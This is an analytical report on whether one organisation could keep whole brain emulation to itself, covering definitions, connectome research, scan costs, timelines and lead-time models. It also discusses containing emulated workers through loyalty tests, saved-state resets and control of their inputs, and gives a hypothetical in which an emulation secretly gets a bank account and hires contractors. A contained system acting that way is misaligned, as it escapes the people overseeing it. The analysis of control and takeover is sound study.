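# Could one project monopolise whole brain emulation? The security and coordination problem

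## What would it mean for one project to hold brain emulation alone?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's brain as software. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes scanning a brain's structure in detail and building a software model so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Each running instance of such a model is called an emulation, or an upload in older texts.

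Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. This report is about whether the first organisation to do so could keep the technology to itself, and for how long. "The holder" means an organisation with exclusive control of emulation. Since there are no emulations to observe, we have to rely on definition and argument to say what that control would consist of.

### What an emulation is

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outputs, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, at some chosen level of detail. In their notation, a system with input I and state x(t) changes by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates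 the first if F also matches f, given a translation between the two systems' states.

Brains probably fail the strict version of this test because they are likely to contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny initial differences grow until two runs diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard. If a model's errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, its behaviour is practically indistinguishable from something the original might have done. An emulated engineer won't do exactly what she would have done next Tuesday, but that hardly matters to an employer who wants her competence.

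Making an emulation takes a scan, a functional model and enough computing power. The scan records the brain's neurons, the connections between them (the connectome), and whatever else about each cell turns out to matter. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) describes the method that many people expect to work first, which is to freeze the brain, analyse it layer by layer, and record the neurons and connections in each layer. This destroys the original brain. The functional model is the set of rules for how neurons respond to input and change with experience, and the scan can't be run without it. The computer must apply those rules to the whole scan fast enough to be useful. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) tries to estimate when the technology might arrive, and adds the condition that some project must be able to afford the computing. He let that budget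 range from $1 million to $1 billion.

This list leaves out understanding how the whole brain works. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesise that the builders need only a database of low-level detail and the local rules that carry the brain from one moment to the next. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) compares emulation to porting software, where a programmer who knows the language can move a program to a new machine without understanding the program. If this is right, a sole holder's main assets would be data and rules, which a thief can copy. It could also own a workforce whose motives it can neither read nor edit, because it would have copied the minds without learning how they work.

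The same feature is also a reason to take the possibility of a monopoly seriously. Technology mostly advances in small steps, and competitors stay close. One participant in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, thought emulation might be an exception because it amounts to stealing a finished design from nature. The participant compared this to an advanced civilisation's nanotechnology in a locked box, where small improvements in lock-picking yield nothing until the box opens. Another participant replied that there is a continuum between learning principles from brains and copying them outright, so useful results could come well before a full emulation is cheap. These might include partial brain emulations, which reproduce some useful part of how a brain works without being a whole person. The first project to achieve full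 emulation would have a smaller advantage if other organisations already had many of these results.

### Why an emulation is unlike an employee or a weapon

The operator of an emulation can copy it, save it, speed it up and delete it, whereas a human employee works in one place at one speed, takes about two decades to raise and train, and can resign.

Hanson explains that if the hardware lets an operator read out a brain's current state and write it into another machine, one mind becomes two, which are identical at the moment of copying and then diverge. The new copy needs no childhood or training, so the number of emulations could grow as fast as factories make hardware and somebody pays for it. Hanson also works through a case in which a brain model needs 10^15 instructions per second and engineers can build nanomechanical computers. A human-shaped body about 7 mm tall could then carry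 a brain that runs some 260 times faster than ours. These are very generous assumptions about hardware, but they illustrate the possible scale, since such an emulation would do more than eight months of thinking in a calendar day.

He also expects an emulation's useful life to be limited, because after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years it might go mad or lose the ability to learn. At 260 times human speed, a thousand subjective years pass in under four calendar years, so an operator would have to keep going back to younger backups.

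Saving and deleting matter as much as copying. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines an operator who saves an emulation at its most alert and productive moment. For each short task, the operator starts a fresh copy from that saved state and deletes it when the task is done. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on any task that takes less than about an hour. The operator could also train thousands or millions of copies with different teaching methods, keep the best performers as the template for the next round, and delete the rest. Both practices depend on emulations that accept deletion. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a family of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

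The comparison with weapons also fails because emulations can help improve the technology, have opinions about their owner, and be copied. Shulman's blog post *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008) describes the first project as a large engineering effort whose staff gain expertise as they go. A later summary in the forum series *SEQ RERUN* gives the next step of the argument, in which the project emulates its own engineers, who then work faster than humans. Copying makes a lead in emulation valuable but also easy to lose, since someone who steals a saved state gets as many workers as they have computers to run, while a stolen bomb is still a single bomb. Hanson warned that a person who lost even one copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies in forced labour.

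### Four kinds of exclusivity

Talk of one project "having" emulation runs together four things that can come apart:

- Exclusive production: only the holder can make a new emulation from a brain.
- Exclusive possession: only the holder has usable copies of its files, meaning its scans and saved states.
- Exclusive operation: only the holder can run emulations, because nobody else has the software, the computing or the decryption keys.
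- Exclusive physical access: emulations reach the physical world only through the holder's robots, money, networks and staff.

Calder, an invented company, has scanned twelve volunteers and keeps their saved states in one building. It runs them on its own machine, and its staff read everything the emulations write before any of it leaves. Calder starts with all four kinds.

Suppose a foreign university independently develops the scanning method and the functional model, and uses them to assemble a complete file from a donor's brain. Calder is no longer the only project that can produce such files. But the university has none of Calder's files and no computer large enough to run its own, so Calder still has every working emulation.

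Suppose the university fails, and a Calder technician steals one volunteer's saved state and sells it. Calder no longer has exclusive possession. The buyers can't scan a brain, and they lack both Calder's software and a big enough machine, so they can't run the file yet. The loss could look harmless for years and then end Calder's monopoly once the software leaks or hardware gets cheap.

A project could lose exclusive operation through a contract. Suppose Calder runs short of computing power, rents a data centre, and sends encrypted saved states to sealed machines that decrypt them only while the emulations run. The data centre's owner can now start and stop the emulations and cut their processor time. If the seals hold, the owner can't copy the emulations or make new ones, and all their output still goes to Calder.

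In the last case, no file leaves Calder and no rival makes progress, but an emulation persuades a night-shift employee to open a bank account for it. A month later it is paying contractors who believe they work for a start-up. Calder is still the only maker, owner and operator of emulations, but it has lost exclusive physical access. A government that insisted on its own direct line to the emulations would lawfully cause the same loss.

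These losses aren't equally serious. Calder can end the lease, and it can close the bank account if it finds out in time, but it can't recall a copied file or undo what the university learned. The losses may also happen together. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that much of the risk depends on whether owners can enforce their property rights in computing. If they can, emulation looks comparatively safe, but if computing time is easy to steal, emulation is more likely to destabilise world politics. Where computers are insecure, a thief who has Calder's software and a saved state doesn't need a data centre, because they can run the emulation on other people's machines.

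### Physical access works in both directions

An emulation can act only through whatever its operator connects to it. Chalmers imagines artificial eyes, ears and limbs, in an ordinary physical environment or a virtual one. Hanson thought crude fingers and eyes would be enough for writing novels or doing mathematics, and that emulated brains might stay in one place and control remote bodies over a fast link. He also thought an emulation with no connection to the world would probably go mad or attempt suicide, so a project that wanted work from its emulations could not isolate them completely.

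Controlling these connections gives the holder power over outsiders. A drug company can't hire the emulated chemists away, and a foreign ministry can't ask them what they have been designing. Anyone who wants the chemists' work has to go to the holder, and the holder also decides which of their designs to build.

The same control gives the holder power over the emulations, since it supplies everything they see and hear of the outside world. They can't call a lawyer or even check the date. Shulman proposes to test loyalty by putting copies through staged situations, which are good tests only if the emulation can't tell them from real ones, and that requires control of its inputs. Hanson points out that someone could torture an emulation and leave no direct physical evidence, so outsiders who never speak to the emulations would have little besides the holder's word for how it treats them.

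The holder would struggle to get the full benefit of both powers at once. If the emulations only answer questions in text, and a human reads each answer before anyone acts on it, containment is fairly easy, but the human reader becomes a bottleneck for minds that think hundreds of times faster. If they run factories, trade and manage staff, the holder gains far more from them, but they have far more ways to get around its controls. Hanson would not try to contain them at all. He argues that violence is more common between groups that live apart, so the best way to keep the peace is to let emulations live, work, lend and trade among ordinary people, and that treating them as property may be especially unwise. If he is right, exclusive access makes a revolt more likely, even though it is meant to prevent one.

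Even a project that shut everyone else out from its emulations would need electricity, chips and a government that lets it operate, which gives outsiders some leverage. In most of the scenarios Sandberg generated, the first emulation needs significantly more energy than a human brain does, and in some it needs more than the world's electricity production at the time he wrote.

### How the question arose

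The idea of a single holder came later than the idea of emulation. Hanson's 1994 essay describes a market with many lenders and many emulations, in which wages fall as copies multiply. He expected that billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every kind of job, which would concentrate the workforce without necessarily concentrating its ownership. He saw no clear military implications beyond the general danger of sudden change. In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute brought neuroscientists and computing specialists to a workshop in Oxford. The participants left social and economic effects aside, so Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap is about feasibility. In a blog post in November 2008, Shulman turned to what a successful project might do with its own emulations. The post was part of a debate between Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected one artificial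 mind to pull rapidly ahead of the rest of the world. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published the debate as a book (MIRI, 2013). Shulman presented his evolutionary argument in January 2010 at an Oxford Martin School seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010). His paper of the same year raises the possibility that one nation, with an economy doubling perhaps every few weeks, could get far enough ahead to disarm the others and hold a monopoly of power. Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values might make organisations somewhat larger than today's, but that there was no particular reason for them to reach the scale of a civilisation. In a paper finished in 2013, Eckersley and Sandberg turned to computer security and asked whether open or closed development would be safer.

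### What a lasting monopoly needs

Lead time is the interval between the first project's working human emulation and the second project's. During that interval, the first project is the only producer by default. A lasting monopoly continues past the point at which others would have caught up, which requires five conditions to hold at once. If each had an independent 80% chance, all five would hold about a third of the time. But the conditions aren't independent. For instance, replacing human staff with loyal emulations also leaves fewer people who could leak.

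1. A lead. It has to be long enough to act in. Rivals who see success coming will be close behind, and how much warning they get depends partly on which ingredient arrives last. Sandberg notes that if the missing piece is neuroscience, the breakthrough may come suddenly, after a long period in which the field seemed to be going nowhere.

2. A use for the lead. Unless the holder turns its head start into something that lasts, the head start simply runs out. Money or better emulations might be enough to stay in front for a while. At the extreme is what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its owner dominate the world. It could end in what he calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making body at the top that no one can challenge.

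3. Loyal emulations. The holder's workers are also the people best placed to betray it, and they may run in very large numbers. Shulman thinks that testing and frequent returns to a trusted saved state could keep them reliable. Hanson doubts that this comes cheap, since copies that never live long enough to adapt to different tasks may innovate much less.

4. Secrecy. The holder must protect both its methods and its files, and a single usable saved state in the wrong hands may be enough to end exclusive possession. The number of people involved makes this harder: Shulman supposed that a billion-dollar project might employ thousands.

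5. No successful rival or agreement. Another project may get there independently, by a different method, and in that case good security at the first one doesn't help. Governments might also ban the technology, share it or put it under joint inspection. Hanson expected a ban without world government, or at least strong multilateral agreements, to fail, because some country would go ahead anyway. Shulman thought that emulations might themselves make a treaty enforceable, with copies loyal to each side serving together on the inspection teams.

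## How near is the technology, and is any project ahead?

Nobody has emulated any animal yet, not even a worm with 300 neurons, so no project has a significant lead. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), the most detailed recent survey of the field, estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. It adds that the total is unlikely to exceed 5,000 even if one counts everyone in the overlapping parts of neuroscience, hardware and software. The evidence on animal emulation includes maps and experiments, but the evidence on human emulation is mostly cost estimates and forecasts, which disagree by large factors.

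### Worm, fly, mouse and human

Researchers published a connectome of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* in 1986, after 15 years of tracing by hand, and have since reconstructed about ten more from individual animals. Yet the best recordings capture only about half of the worm's neurons at once. The best models reproduce its zigzag crawl, or predict its neural activity for about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment by Randi and co-workers that helps to explain the slow progress. It used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often didn't spread as expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

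Critics of brain emulation often cite the worm. Max Schons, who led the survey, replies in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that the worm is hard to record because its head swings nearly twice its own width every second as it crawls. This is a reasonable explanation for the missing recordings, but it explains less well the result of the light experiment, which suggests that even a perfect wiring map omits signals that matter.

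Work on flies has moved faster. The FlyWire project's 2024 map of an adult female's brain has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука. Two maps published in 2026 also include the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to our spinal cord. A team led from Harvard and Princeton published one in June, according to AZoLifeSciences' *New Open Access Connectome Unveils Intricate Fruit Fly Neural Connections* (2026). The Janelia research campus and Google published the other in September, a map of a male fly with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*.

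The best-known fly model, by Philip Shiu and colleagues in 2024, is very simple. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, leaks some of the charge, fires when it reaches a threshold and then resets. Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that every neuron got the same threshold and time constants. The strength of each connection was the number of synapses times a single constant that the researchers found by trial and error. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. They then used light to activate the neurons the model had identified, this time in living flies, and some predictions held while others failed. This is a real scientific result, but Schons points out that the team had to silence most of the virtual brain so that it wouldn't interfere with feeding, and that the model didn't fly,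 learn or socialise.

The largest dense map of a mouse brain covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. Simulations cover much more. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a model of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, which a team ran on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. Nobody has a synapse-level map of a whole mouse cortex, so the team built the model from the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connections between regions. The model is therefore a plausible mouse cortex rather than a copy of a particular mouse's.

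The gap between simulation and data is widest for humans. Computers can already simulate a network of roughly the right size, but nobody has the data to reproduce a particular human brain. Researchers have imaged about a cubic millimetre of human cortex, less than a millionth of the brain, in enough detail to see synapses. By the time of the survey, they had fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in it. In 2024 a group at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of real speed. Schons notes that the group extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which can't show individual cells, and used several times fewer synapses per neuron than a human brain has.

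### The missing rules of learning

More scanning alone would not fix this, because a connectome doesn't show how strong each contact is or how it changes with experience.

Those changes happen on several timescales. A neuron responds to its input within milliseconds, and researchers understand this process fairly well. Synapses strengthen or weaken temporarily over fractions of a second to seconds. Lasting changes in strength take minutes to hours, and the growth and pruning of connections takes days to weeks. The slower the process, the more molecular machinery it involves and the less researchers know about it. Most current models leave out lasting changes.

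A frozen human emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form new memories, so it couldn't carry out a week-long engineering project. It might still be useful for short tasks, since Shulman's scheme of starting a fresh copy for each one needs very little long-term memory. Whoever held such an emulation might therefore benefit from it before anyone had a faithful one. If the learning rules were present but slightly wrong, the result could resemble a person on long-term medication, recognisably the same but with different moods and habits of learning.

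Finding the rules is hard because the methods that resolve synapses destroy the tissue, so researchers can't examine the same synapse twice at that resolution. One alternative is to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them in known ways, and preserve and examine them at different times. A 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, written with an AI's help, estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements would be enough, or whether neurons in dishes learn the way neurons in brains do.

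This affects who could control the technology. A project has to scan each person it emulates, but the rules of learning are probably much the same in everyone, because most of what distinguishes people is in their wiring. An organisation would therefore have to work out the rules only about once, and could then run any sufficiently detailed scan.

### The contenders

Most of the field makes its results freely available. The male fly map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, and anyone can now download it, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. A company that wants to emulate a fly today therefore has no better map than a hobbyist does. Within days of the September publication, hobbyists were connecting fly brains to video games. Mineault checked the demonstrations whose code he could find, and most didn't run a full loop from sensation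 to movement. The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had been overtrained on one song and made little use of what it saw.

Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, has made the boldest claim. On 7 March 2026 it released a video of a virtual fly that walks, grooms itself and feeds, and the next day it announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years and eventually a human. The company shared the code of its brain model, which was based on one that Shiu and colleagues had already published. It had not released the link between the brain model and the simulated body, which was new and which nobody else had. Eon may have withheld the link to keep a monopoly on it, or it may not have finished its write-up. The survey's web edition discloses that Shiu, who co-wrote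 the survey, owns shares in Eon.

Many neuroscientists were unimpressed. According to the essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, they had no data or write-up to examine, and it was unclear how the brain model could control a body without a modelled nerve cord. They also wanted to see known signatures of fly brain activity, such as the moving pattern that tracks which way the fly is facing. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and an adviser to Eon, had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Eon's Michael Andregg conceded that the company couldn't trace the actual motor neurons because nobody had scanned the body. Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, objected that walking was already built into the body model, whose stabilisers and pre-set gaits could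 turn even a noisy signal into a step.

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a preprint from another team, *The digital sphinx*, described a network based on a worm's connectome that could drive a virtual fly's body, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. If such a network can make a fly's body walk, lifelike walking is weak evidence that a model of the fly's brain is right. A reviewer of the preprint took its main purpose to be a rebuttal of Eon. The worm-based network learned to control the body through reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and reward. How far the criticism applies to Eon depends on how it connected its brain model to the virtual body, which it has not disclosed.

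Flourish, a company with $500 million, wants to find the brain's algorithm rather than copy a person. Its funding is large for this field. The survey's short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), puts worldwide funding for basic neuroscience at roughly $0.5 billion a year, though other estimates are several times higher. If it fully succeeded, Flourish would have a new kind of AI, or perhaps a partial brain emulation, but not a workforce of emulated people. However, any account of the brain's algorithm would have to partly explain how the brain learns, so Flourish might gain the knowledge emulation most lacks without scanning anyone.

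At Stanford University, researchers also plan to build a "digital twin" of the human brain, trained on data to be collected over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). A model trained to match recordings may be only a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense. Two other organisations matter for their brain-mapping tools. E11 Bio, a non-profit, labels each neuron with its own combination of proteins so that software can tell neighbours apart. Google's PATHFINDER traces neurons automatically and, according to Schons, cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. Google is thus a leading AI developer that already has much of the expertise needed to map brains.

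None of these groups has shown that it is ahead on emulation itself. Eon claims the most but has published the least evidence for its claims.

### What one human scan would cost

The LessWrong memo gives the most detailed public estimate, but it needs checking. Its author worked with Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, and warns that the model mostly wrote the appendices, which contain much of the arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues also used language models for searching and drafting, and say they reviewed all of the output.

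The estimate relies on expansion microscopy. Technicians soak brain tissue in a gel that swells to many times its original size, which makes synapses visible under a light microscope. The best such method for dense tracing images a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours, or about 1.3 cubic millimetres per microscope per year. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so one microscope would need about 900,000 years. Other microscopes already collect data 56 times as fast, but their images aren't sharp enough to trace neurons. If a microscope could combine that speed with the sharpness needed for tracing, about 16,000 of them could image a human brain in a year.

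The parts for each microscope cost $50,000 to $100,000, so parts for 16,000 microscopes would cost $0.8 billion to $1.6 billion, which the memo rounds to $1 billion to $2 billion. Finished microscopes of this kind cost $175,000 to $250,000 each, or $2.8 billion to $4 billion for all 16,000. The memo's total of about $4 billion would therefore leave little or nothing for anything else. The project would also need 1,000 to 2,000 people to process 1.2 million small blocks of tissue. Storing the compressed images for a year would cost about $2.4 billion in a commercial cloud, or $100 million to $500 million on the project's own machines.

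Most of this arithmetic is correct, but the gel volume is wrong. A one-millimetre block that swells sixteenfold is 1.6 centimetres wide and has a volume of about four millilitres. The appendix gives 16 centimetres and four litres, and so estimates 25 to 30 cubic metres of gel when about 26 litres would be enough. The error overstates the size of the laboratory needed but doesn't affect the main cost. The memo's data volume, about a zettabyte (a billion terabytes), agrees with the survey's web edition. The original edition gives 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, which corresponds to storing two bytes per point instead of one.

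The memo and the survey team disagree about the total cost. Schons expects the first human connectome to cost about $100 billion and later ones to cost tens of billions, even if software takes over the proofreading. Dividing the estimates by the brain's 86 billion neurons makes them easier to compare.

| Basis | Cost per neuron | One human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Recent cost for small animals | about $100 | $8.6 trillion |
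| Schons, scaling up from the mouse | just over $1 | about $100 billion |
| The survey's projected cost for about 2030 | about $1 | $86 billion |
| LessWrong memo | about 5 cents | about $4 billion |

Schons gets his number by multiplying the expected cost of a mouse scan by a thousand, at today's prices for microscopes and storage. The memo's estimate depends on a microscope that nobody has built. The cost per neuron took about four decades to fall from $16,500 in the worm to around $100, a factor of 165, and the memo's estimate requires a further factor of 2,000. That could happen, since the big gains would come from combining techniques that already work separately. A scan might cost $4 billion after several things go right, but no buyer could get that price today.

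The cost matters for monopoly because it limits the number of possible rivals. Dozens of companies and governments could spend $4 billion on something they badly wanted, but only a few large states and the biggest technology companies could spend $100 billion.

### Would advanced AI come first?

Schons's optimistic guess is that the first human emulation will arrive by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, if somebody first succeeds with a small brain and then a mouse. He says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. He also expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains. Such a generic emulation might still do useful work, but it wouldn't reproduce a particular person.

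Forecasts for advanced AI range widely, but most are earlier. In July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. The memo's author expects advanced AI within 20 years and probably within five to ten. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) is at the slow end. Its median expert chose 2050 and its median superforecaster 2047, assuming that such AI arrives this century. Its definition was demanding, requiring the AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

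On the Metaculus dates, advanced AI comes at least 15 years before emulation. The dates are close only if one combines the slowest mainstream AI forecast with Schons's optimistic date for emulation. Advanced AI will probably come first, but that is far from certain.

Emulation might then follow quickly. The memo puts the gap at about six months if everything works the first time, and more realistically at over a year. AI could take over the image analysis and plan the experiments, but it couldn't speed up the chemistry or the growth of cultured neurons, which need one to three months to mature. The project would also want to scan and emulate at least one mouse before it destroyed a human brain, which would add several months. The chemical steps of the human scan would then take several weeks, however many machines there were. The six-month schedule would also require many more microscopes.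 Scanning a brain in three months instead of a year takes about 64,000 of them, which fits the roughly $10 billion of equipment that the memo allows for this case.

Schons is more doubtful about how much AI can speed up the work. It involves dozens of interdependent steps, and much of the skill comes from years of handling tissue. He was writing about AI progress in general, not about a world full of superhuman researchers, so the two views don't flatly contradict each other. But six months looks to me like a lower bound rather than a central estimate.

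If advanced AI does come first, whoever leads in AI at that point will most likely control emulation. That organisation would have automated researchers to work out the rules of learning, software to trace the neurons, money for microscopes, and computers to run the result. A neuroscience start-up with ten years of experience would have little that could compete with this. The memo estimates that $100 million spent on emulation before advanced AI would bring the first emulation forward by only about ten days, because AI would soon redo most of the early work. If that is even roughly right, the present contenders' head starts give them very little advantage.

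This inference could fail in a few ways. The leading AI company may not want emulations. According to the memo, purpose-built AI would beat them at almost all cognitive work. If so, the first project might be a sideline for someone with a special reason to want a human mind. The leader might also sell access to its AI, which a university or foreign government could use to build its own emulations. And a state good at making microscopes and staffing laboratories could make up for somewhat weaker AI, since so much of the remaining work is physical.

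### What could reverse the order

A long moratorium on AI development is the clearest way for emulation to arrive before advanced AI, but how long it must last depends on when it starts. If governments stopped AI at roughly its present level, the moratorium would have to last more than 20 years, assuming Schons's optimistic date for emulation. If they stopped it later, when AI could already do most of the research but before anyone built something far more capable, emulation might need only another year or so. The memo presents this second case as the best argument for funding emulation, but gives a rough guess of 1% for the chance that emulations are useful for safety and countries also agree on a moratorium. The agreement would also have to last until the emulation project finished. If it had a one-in-twelve chance of collapsing each month, it would have only slightly more than a one-in-three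 chance of outlasting a twelve-month project.

The other route is a crash programme. According to the survey's summary, about $100 million would pay for an attempt at an insect-sized brain, and about $1 billion for an attempt at a mouse brain. At $10 billion or more, the summary describes a possible joint effort, "in about a decade or more", by governments, philanthropists and industry on the scale of CERN or the Human Genome Project. Schons sketches a "Brain Fab", a single facility with its own imaging, recording, animal housing and computing.

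Ten billion dollars probably wouldn't be enough for emulation to overtake AI on the faster forecasts, since the coalition wouldn't start for a decade. The memo's author thinks that spending on the scale of AI investment, hundreds of billions of dollars, would meaningfully change the dates, but doubts that anyone will provide it. Staff would also be scarce. A programme could buy thousands of microscopes, but there are fewer than 500 specialists in the world, so it would spend its first years training people. It would also have to emulate a small brain and a mouse brain before it could sensibly try a human one.

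A crash programme would also change who controls the technology. In a CERN-like coalition, many members would have a claim to the scans and methods from the beginning, so no single party would start with exclusive control. A secret national programme, by contrast, could hire a large share of the world's specialists and stop them from publishing, so everyone else would have only the fly brain maps.

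## What decides how large the first project's lead would be?

Emulating a brain requires a scan, a functional model and enough computing power, and whichever arrives last determines when the first emulation can run. A project that is years ahead in mapping brains can therefore finish level with its rivals if all of them are waiting for the same missing part. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* credits Bostrom with the point that the order in which the three arrive affects how much warning the world gets. The order also affects how long the first project stays alone and how many emulations it can run on its first day. The evidence on these points consists of arguments and one simulation, whose inputs are mostly its designer's guesses.

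### Waiting for computers, microscopes or an idea

Suppose computing power is the last requirement to be met, so that several groups have scans and a working functional model but none can afford a big enough machine. Sandberg expects plenty of warning, because the groups will already have emulated smaller animals and anyone can work out roughly when emulating a human brain will become affordable. All the groups buy computing at similar prices, so the one with the largest budget finishes first, and its lead depends on how much larger its budget is. If the price of computing halves every two years, a rival with half the leader's budget is two years behind, and a rival with a tenth of it is more than six and a half years behind. Groups with similar budgets finish within months of each other.

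A group can stretch its hardware budget. In *Billion Dollar Bots*, the economist James Miller (2008) imagines one with $300 million to spend on hardware. He argues that it should rent other people's machines at off-peak times rather than buy a computer. If a thousand hours were enough to prove that its emulation worked, it could use roughly $3 billion of hardware. It might also accept an emulation that takes ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. The leader can do the same things, so they don't help others catch up, but they suggest that the first emulation will be slow and run only briefly. Being first would then bring a lot of prestige but little else for a while.

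If scanning is the last requirement to be met, the project that owns the scanning plant will have the lead. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the LessWrong memo behind the $4 billion estimate for a human scan, treats making 16,000 microscopes as a modest industrial job. It identifies component supply as the likely main constraint, so a project that bought the right components early could hold back an equally well-funded rival. The memo estimates peak employment at 1,500 to 4,000 people, about as many as at one large factory, and a workforce of that size would be hard to hide from a foreign intelligence service.

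The lead then depends on when each plant opens and how big it is. Suppose the first plant takes twelve months to scan a brain, and a rival opens a year later with four times as many microscopes and takes three months. The first project's lead is three months, despite its one-year head start. Sandberg adds that when scanning is the bottleneck, a few brains may serve as templates for many emulations, so whoever picks the first volunteers also decides who makes up much of the early workforce.

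Unlike scans and computers, the functional model is knowledge, so a project can't simply buy more of it. Suppose scans are already in storage and fast computers are plentiful when one team works out how synapses change with experience. That team can run every scan it owns almost at once, in as many copies as its computers allow, and its rivals may have had no sign that it was close. How long its lead would last is very hard to predict, because a rival with its own scans and computers needs only the same insight, which it might get from a leaked file within a week or not for twenty years.

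This story holds only if the stored scans recorded the right things. The memo warns that a project could scan a human brain and then discover that it had missed an important molecular marker, or that its resolution was too low in some region. By then the brain is gone. If the successful functional model needs a measurement that nobody took, the old scans are useless and everyone has to scan new brains.

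### How many emulations on the first day?

A hardware overhang is computing power that already exists when emulation first works, so that many copies can run at once. It grows for as long as computers improve while scanning or neuroscience holds everything up. Sandberg's 2014 model tries to estimate how large it could get. Each run of the model draws the following at random:

1. The level of detail an emulation needs. The draw centres on a detailed model of neurons' electrical behaviour, the level that participants in the 2007 Oxford workshop favoured, with a spread of about one level on the roadmap's scale. This fixes the computing requirement, C.
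2. The budget for computing, B, between $1 million and $1 billion, with every tenfold range equally likely.
3. The future of computing per dollar, M(t). Sandberg resamples historical data and fits an S-shaped curve, so each run gets its own version of Moore's law that eventually levels off. Computing is ready when M(t) × B = C.
4. The date when large-scale scanning research begins, at some point in the 30 years after 2014. Success takes about ten more years, with a standard deviation of ten.
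5. The time neuroscience takes from that same starting date, with a much wider standard deviation of 30 years.

Emulation arrives when the last of the three ingredients does. Sandberg ran this model 100,000 times, then repeated the runs with an older computing data set and with a curve that never levels off.

| Computing trend | Median arrival | Middle half of arrivals | Computing never suffices | Last to arrive |
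|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main data, levelling off | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% of runs | computing 56%, scanning 8%, neuroscience 35% |
| Older data, levelling off | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% of runs | computing 32%, scanning 17%, neuroscience 51% |
| Pure exponential | 2115 | 2101–2129 | no limit in the long run | usually computing |

The dates are now mostly of historical interest, and they cover only the runs in which emulation arrives. Sandberg himself wanted readers to treat them very sceptically. The last column matters more for monopoly, but it is unstable. Using a different set of historical computing data makes neuroscience the usual bottleneck instead of computing. In the main version, the 90% interval for computing per dollar in 2100 spans about 37 powers of ten. The model is too uncertain about computing to predict which ingredient will come last, but it does show what follows from each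 case.

Sandberg measures the overhang by how many emulations $1 million can run when the technology arrives. He thinks emulations become roughly competitive with human workers once $1 million can run one. If computing comes last, the number is between 0.001 and 1, because the project has just spent its whole budget of up to $1 billion on a single copy. Otherwise, it can be enormous. The densest half of the runs falls below 1,000, but a quarter of runs exceed several billion and a tenth exceed 10^16, which is more than a million copies for every person alive. In the most extreme runs, the brain turns out to be simple and the breakthrough comes long after computers became powerful enough. Sandberg says it is unclear how plausible these runs are.

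Sandberg's model contains only one project, so it can estimate an overhang but not a lead time. It also leaves out the cost of scanning, an omission he lists among its gaps. That gap now looks large, because even the optimistic cost estimate for scanning one human brain is four times his largest computing budget.

### Is earlier emulation safer?

Eckersley and Sandberg think the danger of emulation probably depends on the order in which the research happens. They conclude that developing it sooner would be broadly safer, because computers would still be slower, which would make the effects more gradual.

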